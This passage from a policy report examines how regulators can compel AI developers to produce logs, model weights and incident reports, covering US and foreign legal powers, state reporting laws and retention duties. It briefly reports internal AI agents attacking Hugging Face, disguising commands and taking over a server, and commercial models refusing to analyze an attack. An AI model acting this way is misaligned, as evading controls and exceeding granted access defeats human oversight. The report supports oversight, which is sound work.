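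The ruling also helps against a developer that offers only the results of its own search. Wang found that conversations without the plaintiffs' content could still be relevant because they might bear on OpenAI's defense. In an incident, runs in which an agent did nothing wrong may also be relevant, because they may show whether a safeguard usually worked.

The privacy objection is sound if the agency wants customers' conversations and has only a subpoena, since the Stored Communications Act normally requires the government to get a warrant. The order the newspapers won doesn't change that. The objection is much weaker for a developer's internal tests, because there may be no users. If an agent copied someone's personal data during a test, the developer can remove it and send the rest.

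### Stored abroad

An American developer usually can't defeat an American demand for its logs by storing them abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 makes this explicit for customers' data by requiring a provider to produce whatever data it possesses or controls, wherever it stores it. Congress passed the Act while Microsoft was still fighting a December 2013 warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. The Supreme Court dismissed that case as moot in April 2018, more than four years after the warrant.

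A developer's objection is stronger if another country's law forbids the disclosure. The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand on this ground. This applies only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and the other country has an agreement with the US government under the Act. An official can avoid most of this delay by asking separately for data that no foreign law protects, such as the model's version.

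Officials outside the United States have traditionally needed mutual legal assistance to get customers' content from American providers. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average. The CLOUD Act agreements with the United Kingdom, in force since October 2022, and Australia, in force since January 2024, let investigators send orders directly to the provider. The wait then depends on the deadline in the order and on whether the provider objects.

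These agreements cover only serious crimes, and British and Australian investigators can't use them to target people in the United States. If a customer's agent had attacked Medicare, Australian police could perhaps have used an order under one of them to get the prompts, but Services Australia could not. Getting the logs of the actual breach required no such order, because they came from OpenAI's own run and weren't a customer's communications.

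A foreign regulator without a usable agreement should ask the developer to hand over its internal records voluntarily, and ask police in the regulator's own country to request that any customer data be preserved. The regulator can also give the victim's logs to a US agency that has its own power to compel records. That agency still needs its own lawful purpose, and may not be able to share everything it gets.

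### Technically impossible

Sometimes a developer can't produce what an official wants. The logs may have expired, or a customer's contract may have prevented the developer from storing them. But a developer may also say "impossible" when it means that a search would take three days or many processors.

In the copyright case, the newspapers and OpenAI were still arguing about OpenAI's search tools more than two and a half years after the lawsuit began. On July 9, 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, saying it had misrepresented for two years its ability to search its training data and logs. They said an employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). They also accused OpenAI of deleting conversations, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported. OpenAI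 called the allegations "blatantly false". On August 14 it told the court that it had neither broken the preservation order nor misstated what it could search, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. News outlets have reported no ruling on the motion.

An official can shorten this argument by getting an answer from an engineer early on. The demand could say:

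"For each item you cannot provide, the engineer responsible for the relevant system must state under penalty of perjury whether the data ever existed, whether and when you deleted it, what searches you have tried, and how long a full search would take. Send whatever part you can retrieve today."

### A six-hour demand for logs, and a demand for weights

A court can reject even a reasonable demand if the penalty for refusing comes too quickly. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show police their guest registers on request, and officers could arrest an owner who refused. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the request before facing a penalty. Review is required only if the owner objects. An ordinary administrative subpoena meets this requirement because the recipient can object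 in court before any penalty.

A demand with a six-hour deadline should therefore explain how to object. It could add, "If you object to an item, tell us why within two hours and answer the others. We will not seek a penalty for that item until a judge has ruled." A judge might still find six hours too short for some items, but the deadline is easier to defend because the sample demand accepts "not known" and partial answers.

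Under *Patel*, officials also have some faster options. The company can consent, or a judge can issue a warrant without hearing from the company first. If officers reasonably suspect that a business will alter its records, the officers can guard the records until the hearing. The equivalent for logs would be for the developer to encrypt a copy and leave it with an outside company, with nobody opening it before the judge decides.

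The emergency exception lets officers search without a warrant when waiting for one would be too dangerous. It might apply if an agent were currently disrupting a hospital and the developer's control server were the only place to find out how. It would rarely cover logs of an attack that ended last week, particularly because a judge can approve a warrant by telephone. It also doesn't require engineers to run a search, and officers in a data center would have little chance of finding the right files without the engineers' help.

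The Supreme Court applies a looser rule to closely regulated industries, but it identified only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. AI development is unlikely to qualify until Congress or the states regulate it in much more detail.

The same tests give a different result for the weights:

| Test | Six-hour demand for logs | Demand for a copy of the weights |
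|---|---|---|
| Authority | Most information powers cover records | Few powers mention weights or anything like them |
| Definiteness | Good, if it lists dates and addresses | Good, since it names one file |
| Relevance | The logs record what the agents did | The weights don't, though they help to test what the model could do |
| Excess | A short extract is enough for most first questions | A hash or a supervised test would usually do |
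| Property | Addresses and times have little value to competitors | A leak could destroy much of the product's value |

In *Morton Salt*, one of the companies warned that the FTC's power to require reports might let it make car manufacturers file automobiles. The Supreme Court replied that the limits on that power would stop the agency well short of this. Using a power to require reports to demand weights is uncomfortably close to that example, because the agency is asking for the product itself.

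The property argument has limited force because, under *Monsanto*, a company generally can't stop a taking that the law authorizes if it can sue for compensation afterwards. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has successfully argued that the government appropriated a trade secret outright, as it might appropriate land. A developer forced to transfer its weights could make that argument more strongly than xAI can, since the government would hold a working copy. But the developer's best defense is that the statute never authorized the transfer. Even if the agency won, it could owe an enormous sum if the copy leaked.

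### How long enforcement takes

Courts can move quickly. On January 17, 2023, a federal judge in Washington issued a search warrant for records of Donald Trump's Twitter account. Twitter missed the January 27 deadline because it wanted the court to decide first whether it could tell Trump about the warrant. On February 7 the judge held the company in contempt and set a fine that would start at $50,000 a day and double daily. Twitter finished handing over the records on February 9 and had to pay $350,000. An appeals court upheld the fine.

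This is one of the fastest documented cases of a court forcing a large technology company to hand over data, and it still took 13 days after the deadline.

| Dispute | Counted from | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant to Twitter | Missed deadline, January 27, 2023 | Complete records, February 9, 2023 | 13 |
| 20 million ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's request to reconsider, November 12, 2025 | District judge's ruling, January 5, 2026 | 54 |
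| Senate subpoena to Backpage's chief executive | Subpoena, October 1, 2015 | Order to comply, August 5, 2016 | 309 |
| FTC order to Morton Salt | Order, September 2, 1947 | Supreme Court ruling, February 6, 1950 | 888 |

The last three rows end with a ruling, so the information could have arrived even later. *Morton Salt* is an extreme case because it raised a new legal question and went to the Supreme Court. A first dispute over weights might also do both.

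These cases suggest that the 30 days of litigation in the invented case at the start were optimistic for a contested agency demand. If the court had taken 54 days, the total would have risen from 49 days to 73. Prosecutors dealing with Twitter had a warrant and a judge who already knew the case, advantages a regulator often lacks. A regulator can partly make up for this by drafting the court papers alongside the demand and asking the Justice Department which lawyer would file them. It should also ask the court to order preservation first. In the OpenAI case, the duty to stop deleting began with the order of May 13, 2025, which came 237 days before Judge Stein ruled on the sample.

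### Cruise's partial answer

A company can also answer on time and leave out the most important fact. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

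The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator. On a video call the morning after the crash, employees summarized it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but technical problems kept that part from playing. The one-day report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although it had to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video the same day, but didn't correct the written account, even in its ten-day report.

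NHTSA therefore had both accurate information and a false description of the crash within about a day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the car's second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown officials the whole video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash.

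Cruise's fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November the company admitted giving a false record to a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms for three years, partly because it had cooperated and shared some privileged documents. In California it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). Losing its permits hurt Cruise more than the fines did, and it replaced its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

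An official can guard against a similar answer from an AI developer in several ways:

- **Ask about the aftermath.** Cruise described the collision but not what the car did next. The AI version of that question is, "After you stopped the run, did any agent, copied program or stolen credential remain active?"
- **Get raw records with every summary, and have somebody compare them the same day.** Having the video didn't help until somebody noticed that the report omitted part of it. For an agent, this could mean checking the developer's timeline against 20 transcripts that the agency picks itself.
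- **Keep a copy of anything the company presents live.** A failed video or a frozen screen should lead to a second viewing before the call ends.
- **Check a second source.** The victim, the cloud host and any outside storage service each have part of the record. If Hugging Face's logs show 400 connections from an address and the developer reports 250, the official has a precise question to ask.
- **Require a sworn certificate and prompt corrections.** A named employee should certify what the company searched, what it left out and that the answer is complete as far as they know. The company should correct any mistake within 24 hours of finding it.

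A certificate is useful mainly for establishing who looked, and where. It won't reveal a fact that the company hasn't discovered. Before July 20, for example, it wouldn't have revealed OpenAI's role in the July attack.

### What refusal and lying cost

| Consequence | Size | How it affects a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine under section 705 of the Defense Production Act | $10,000, or probably $200,000 under the general fines law | Negligible |
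| Fine under the EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Serious, but months later |
| Fine from Ofcom | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | Serious, but hard to collect from a company with no UK assets |
| Civil contempt of a US court | Whatever the judge thinks will produce compliance | Serious within days |
| False statement to a US federal agency | Up to five years in prison in most cases; a company can be fined $500,000 or more | Minor for the company, frightening for the employee |
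| False record meant to obstruct a federal investigation | Up to 20 years in prison; the same fine for a company | The same |

The Los Angeles Times put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in July. A $10,000 fine is about a hundred-millionth of that, so no company of that size would hand over its weights to avoid one. Twitter, by contrast, faced fines that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, so the total would have passed $1.6 billion after 15 days. But a US agency normally has to win a court order before it can ask for contempt, so it can seek such fines only after the delays above.

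False answers carry much heavier penalties than late ones, and the law on false statements covers unsworn answers too. A company that fears these penalties may say as little as possible. Accepting "not known" as an answer makes this less likely.

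## Arrangements made before an incident

A statute can shorten a developer's deadline, but it can't restore a log that nobody kept or tell an official whom to call at 3 am. Somebody has to deal with those problems before the incident. Several of the delays in 2026 had fairly simple remedies:

| What went wrong | What would have helped |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat in an inbox for public tip-offs for almost 36 hours | A named contact on each side, with a telephone that somebody answers at night |
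| Agent transcripts from July had no times for individual actions | An agreed log format that includes them |
| Commercial AI models refused to analyze the attack on Hugging Face | A vetted model on the investigators' own machines |
| Outside reviewers couldn't query the main model after OpenAI locked it | A supervised way of testing a sealed checkpoint |
| Alabama served its subpoena 34 days after OpenAI disclosed its role | A draft demand with the legal basis already settled |

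Analysts also need security clearances, signed confidentiality terms and working accounts, or they may be unable to open the files when they arrive.

The invented 49-day case would have taken 19 days with a cooperative developer. Suppose the agency had settled the legal basis and drafted the demand beforehand, so that both took one day, and an agreed format had cut the analysis from seven days to two:

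unprepared = 5 + 4 + 3 + 7 = 19 days

prepared = 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 days

Preparation may make a developer less likely to refuse, since the two sides will already have argued about confidentiality and search tools. If the developer still refuses, preparation can't remove the 30 days in court.

### Incident reports to California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. The laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The deadlines below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and the text of California's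 SB 53 at Counsel Stack.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
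| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Contacts on file | None required | Three, updated at least every two years | Three, updated at least every year |

A developer can satisfy the 24-hour warning duty by telling any appropriate authority, including the police, instead of the office that handles the other reports. The state's AI specialists could therefore hear of the most dangerous incidents last, unless they have asked police and emergency services to call them.

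#### What counts as an incident

New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, and California's definition is essentially the same. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
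- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

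These are high thresholds. If a thief copied a developer's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody got hurt. The EU's Code of Practice would require the developer to report the same theft within five days.

California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last item on the list could apply. Some agents had disguised their commands and taken over an internal server, which looks like getting around controls. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well the agents could hack. OpenAI could still have argued that the behavior didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

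If the attack qualified and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report was due in California by August 4, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23. OpenAI told the public before either date, so the definition matters more than the deadline here. The definition matters even more in the Medicare case, which probably triggered none of the four items.

#### What a state can ask next

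The first report can be very short. It needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California's and New York's reporting forms also include a question about whether the developer was using the model internally. Under all three laws, a developer that learns more later may send an amended report but doesn't have to. CIRCIA, by contrast, will require updates until the incident is over.

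None of the three laws requires a developer to keep agent transcripts or network logs, and none gives the office that receives a report an express power to demand them. New York's law comes closest, because its new office can write rules requiring additional reporting, including information after a critical safety incident. Such a rule could require developers to provide the model version, the systems affected and an extract from the logs within a day of the first report. But the law provides only that the office "may consider" such requirements, so a developer might challenge a demanding rule, and the office would do better to face that challenge before an incident.

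From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the law's safety rules and their own published frameworks, which must explain how they identify and respond to incidents. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, much as Amazon did when bank examiners visited in 2019. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. An audit could reveal poor record-keeping before an emergency but would be little help in the first week of one.

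The most useful routine document may be the summary of risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers send this summary to all three states, normally every three months. The agents in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases were running internally, and an official who had read a recent summary would at least know which internal systems to ask about.

If a state needs the logs themselves, its attorney general will usually have to use an older investigative power, as Alabama's did. California's lawsuit suggests that this route can produce a lot of information, but not within hours. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17.

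The fines in New York and Illinois go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a covered model has to report incidents but faces no fine under those sections for failing to do so.

#### Whether the states are ready

New York has opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by January 1, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT, the new office within the state's financial regulator, made its first full-time hire only in September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported. Specialists from elsewhere in the regulator were already working on the RAISE Act, and more staff were due to join. The state has also set up a center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems, backed by $55 million.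 The center could supply people able to read agent logs, provided that the state arranges their access before an incident.

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state to publish its first annual summary of incidents by January 1, 2027. The summary will be anonymized, but it should indicate roughly how many events developers think meet the definition. If the summary shows almost none, after a year with dozens of known agent incidents, legislators will have good reason to lower the threshold.

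### Whether federal law displaces the state duties

By early December 2026, no federal statute or order had overridden the three laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel a state law. A developer should assume it must report unless a court rules otherwise.

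The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, audits and risk transparency. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the bill does. She hasn't released the full revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under her proposal, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive a longer federal one. However, someone would have to decide which law was "more protective" if, for example, the federal law had a longer deadline but a broader definition of an incident.

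The industry's main argument for a single federal rule is cost. CCIA, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers every kind of state AI law, so it is very weak evidence of the cost of requiring a short incident report from a handful of large companies.

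The California, New York and Illinois laws already let a developer report under an equivalent federal rule instead, once the state has designated that rule. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of the report at the same time. California and Illinois don't, so officials there could lose direct access to the reports.

### Voluntary access

Since August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the US government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The agreements gave the center access to major new models before and after their release. The announced terms covered research and testing, and didn't mention handing over logs after an incident. An agreement based on model releases may also not cover an internal research model, like the one mainly responsible for the July attack.

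Testing agreements still save time in an emergency, because the two sides already have accounts, secure connections and people who know one another. A short annex on incident data could commit the developer to tell the center within 24 hours which model was involved, preserve the relevant runs and provide supervised access to the exact version. The UK's AI Security Institute could ask for the same terms, though it too depends on the company's goodwill, as it found when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

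In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. An evaluator already there in July could have started reading transcripts as soon as the third alert came in. Evaluators' contracts would need to let them read internal agent runs without asking first, choose the dates they examine, and tell a government what they find. If they couldn't tell a government, an official would still have to send a demand to the company.

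On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so it gives officials no legal right to incident data. An auditor could still usefully check, for example, whether a company can list every running copy of a model within an hour.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US stock-market regulators have tried to make information available before the next emergency. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Investigators had to combine records in different formats from many exchanges and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the derivatives regulator published their final report on September 30, 147 days after the crash.

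The SEC responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order and trade in US stocks and options. Firms must synchronize their clocks, identify each order in a standard way and report by 8 am on the next trading day. Regulators can then follow an order between firms without asking each one for records.

The Consolidated Audit Trail took a long time to build. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved the detailed plan in November 2016. The exchanges later replaced the contractor, and brokers started reporting only in June 2020, ten years after the flash crash. In 2016, the SEC estimated that the industry would spend $2.4 billion setting up the system and $1.7 billion a year after that. Critics objected that the government was collecting data about millions of innocent investors. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring firms to report individual investors' names,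 addresses and years of birth.

A central database of AI logs would have the same problems, and the logs would reveal more than a list of trades does. The standard format is still worth copying. If every developer recorded the time of each action, the model version, the job ID and the network address contacted in the same format, an investigator could quickly compare OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. The companies could hold the records themselves until somebody had a legal reason to ask for them.

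### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing its own inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the program to every plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each site normally has at least two inspectors. The plant provides their office, and its operator must give them the same immediate access that regular employees have. The operator must also notify the Commission of an emergency within an hour.

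The inspectors have a great advantage in an incident because they already know the plant. The program is cheap for an industry of this size, and plant operators pay for the inspectors through fees. The Commission charged roughly $300 an hour in 2023, so two inspectors working 2,000 hours each would cost about $1.2 million a year.

But inspectors can miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, after years of corrosion with inspectors on site. An inspector at an AI developer would have a harder job, since hundreds of agents can exchange messages where none of the company's staff is watching. Still, such an inspector might have asked more questions about the June 27 and July 5 alerts than OpenAI's responders did. Unlike an evaluator the company invites, a resident inspector works for the regulator, and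 the company can't end the arrangement.

### Making developers keep their logs

A duty to keep logs has the strongest case of all the proposed reforms, because powers to compel information are useless once the evidence is gone. Requiring developers to keep logs for at least a year would have covered all the 2026 cases described at the start, in which the government took up to about four months to find out.

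Storage is affordable. The 50 petabytes that OpenAI was searching for past misbehavior are 50 million gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them would cost:

50 million × $0.02 = $1 million a month

That is about what OpenAI was spending on two days of the search. A rule could reduce the cost further by exempting large intermediate files that an investigator is unlikely to need.

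The more serious objection is that a retention duty could enable surveillance. If developers had to keep all customer conversations for a year, police and private litigants could seek them all, and hospitals and law firms would lose their zero-retention contracts. The duty should therefore cover developers' internal agent runs and pre-release tests, which usually involve no customers. For customers' agents, the law could require developers to keep only account details, the model version and safety alerts, leaving the text with the customer.

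Stored logs are also a target for thieves, since transcripts of an attack may contain working malware and stolen passwords. Developers can encrypt the logs and require two people to approve access, but no precaution makes a large archive completely safe. This is a reason to set a maximum retention period as well as a minimum.

### Standing orders, draft demands and exercises

A standing order would require developers to report certain facts whenever a certain kind of event occurs, as NHTSA's order does for car crashes. It could cover events that don't meet the states' definition of an incident, such as thefts of weights and takeovers of internal servers that injure nobody. Developers would object to reporting hundreds of trivial events, and a small office like New York's could easily miss the important ones among them. The order could require immediate reports only when an agent gained access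 it shouldn't have had, and have developers list the other events in a monthly table.

States would gain more from these reports if they pooled them. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes sharing them through a platform that financial regulators already have. New York's law lets its office send reports to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include other states. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the office should remove working credentials and attack code before sharing a report widely.

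An agency can draft its demands without waiting for a new law. A useful file would contain the six-hour demand, a preservation letter, a one-sentence statement of purpose for each likely kind of incident, and the court papers to file if a developer refuses. Officials may send a standard form without checking that it fits the incident, and a judge may then find half the items irrelevant to the case. Leaving the dates, addresses and reasons blank would make officials justify them each time, and a yearly review would catch expired powers such as section 705.

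Exercises can show whether these arrangements work. In 2024, CISA held two with AI companies and other agencies, and used them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. A harder test would be to call a developer's listed contact in the early hours of a Sunday, ask for the hash of a named model and the network logs for one address, and time the response. Companies may object that this takes engineers away from their work and could reveal security details. Limiting the tests to one short exercise every six months, with invented data for the sensitive parts, would address most of these concerns. Companies will probably perform better when they expect a test, so at least some calls should come without warning.

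### An emergency information power for AI

None of the American powers described so far combines a clear basis in AI incidents with a deadline measured in hours. Congress could create one. A workable version might read:

"If the agency reasonably suspects that an AI system is causing or has recently caused serious harm or unauthorized access, it may require any developer, operator or hosting company to state within 24 hours which model and account were involved, whether the system is still running, and which other systems it has contacted, and to provide the supporting logs."

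Reasonable suspicion would be enough to use the power, which avoids the problem with the trigger in the UK's proposed AI clause. The power would also apply to an operator like Trajectory Labs and to a company that doesn't yet know its agents are responsible.

The best argument against giving the government power to compel this information is that it could misuse that power. A company in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Defense Department might reasonably fear an "emergency" demand meant to punish it. Congress could require a judge to review each demand within two days, bar the agency from using the answers for anything except the incident, and require the number of demands to be published every year. It should also bar demands for copies of the weights, and for customers' conversations unless the agency has a warrant. A determined administration could still exaggerate an emergency, and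 a judge would have little time to check.

Some developers may search less carefully for incidents if anything they find can lead to a demand for information. The law could give a company that reports an incident first limited protection from fines, as CIRCIA does, but not one that hides it. A duty to keep logs would also help, because the evidence would still exist when someone else discovered the incident.

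Passing such a law may take years. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for binding rules on the most advanced models, but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain. In the meantime, agencies can use their existing powers to exchange phone numbers with developers, agree on a log format and run exercises.
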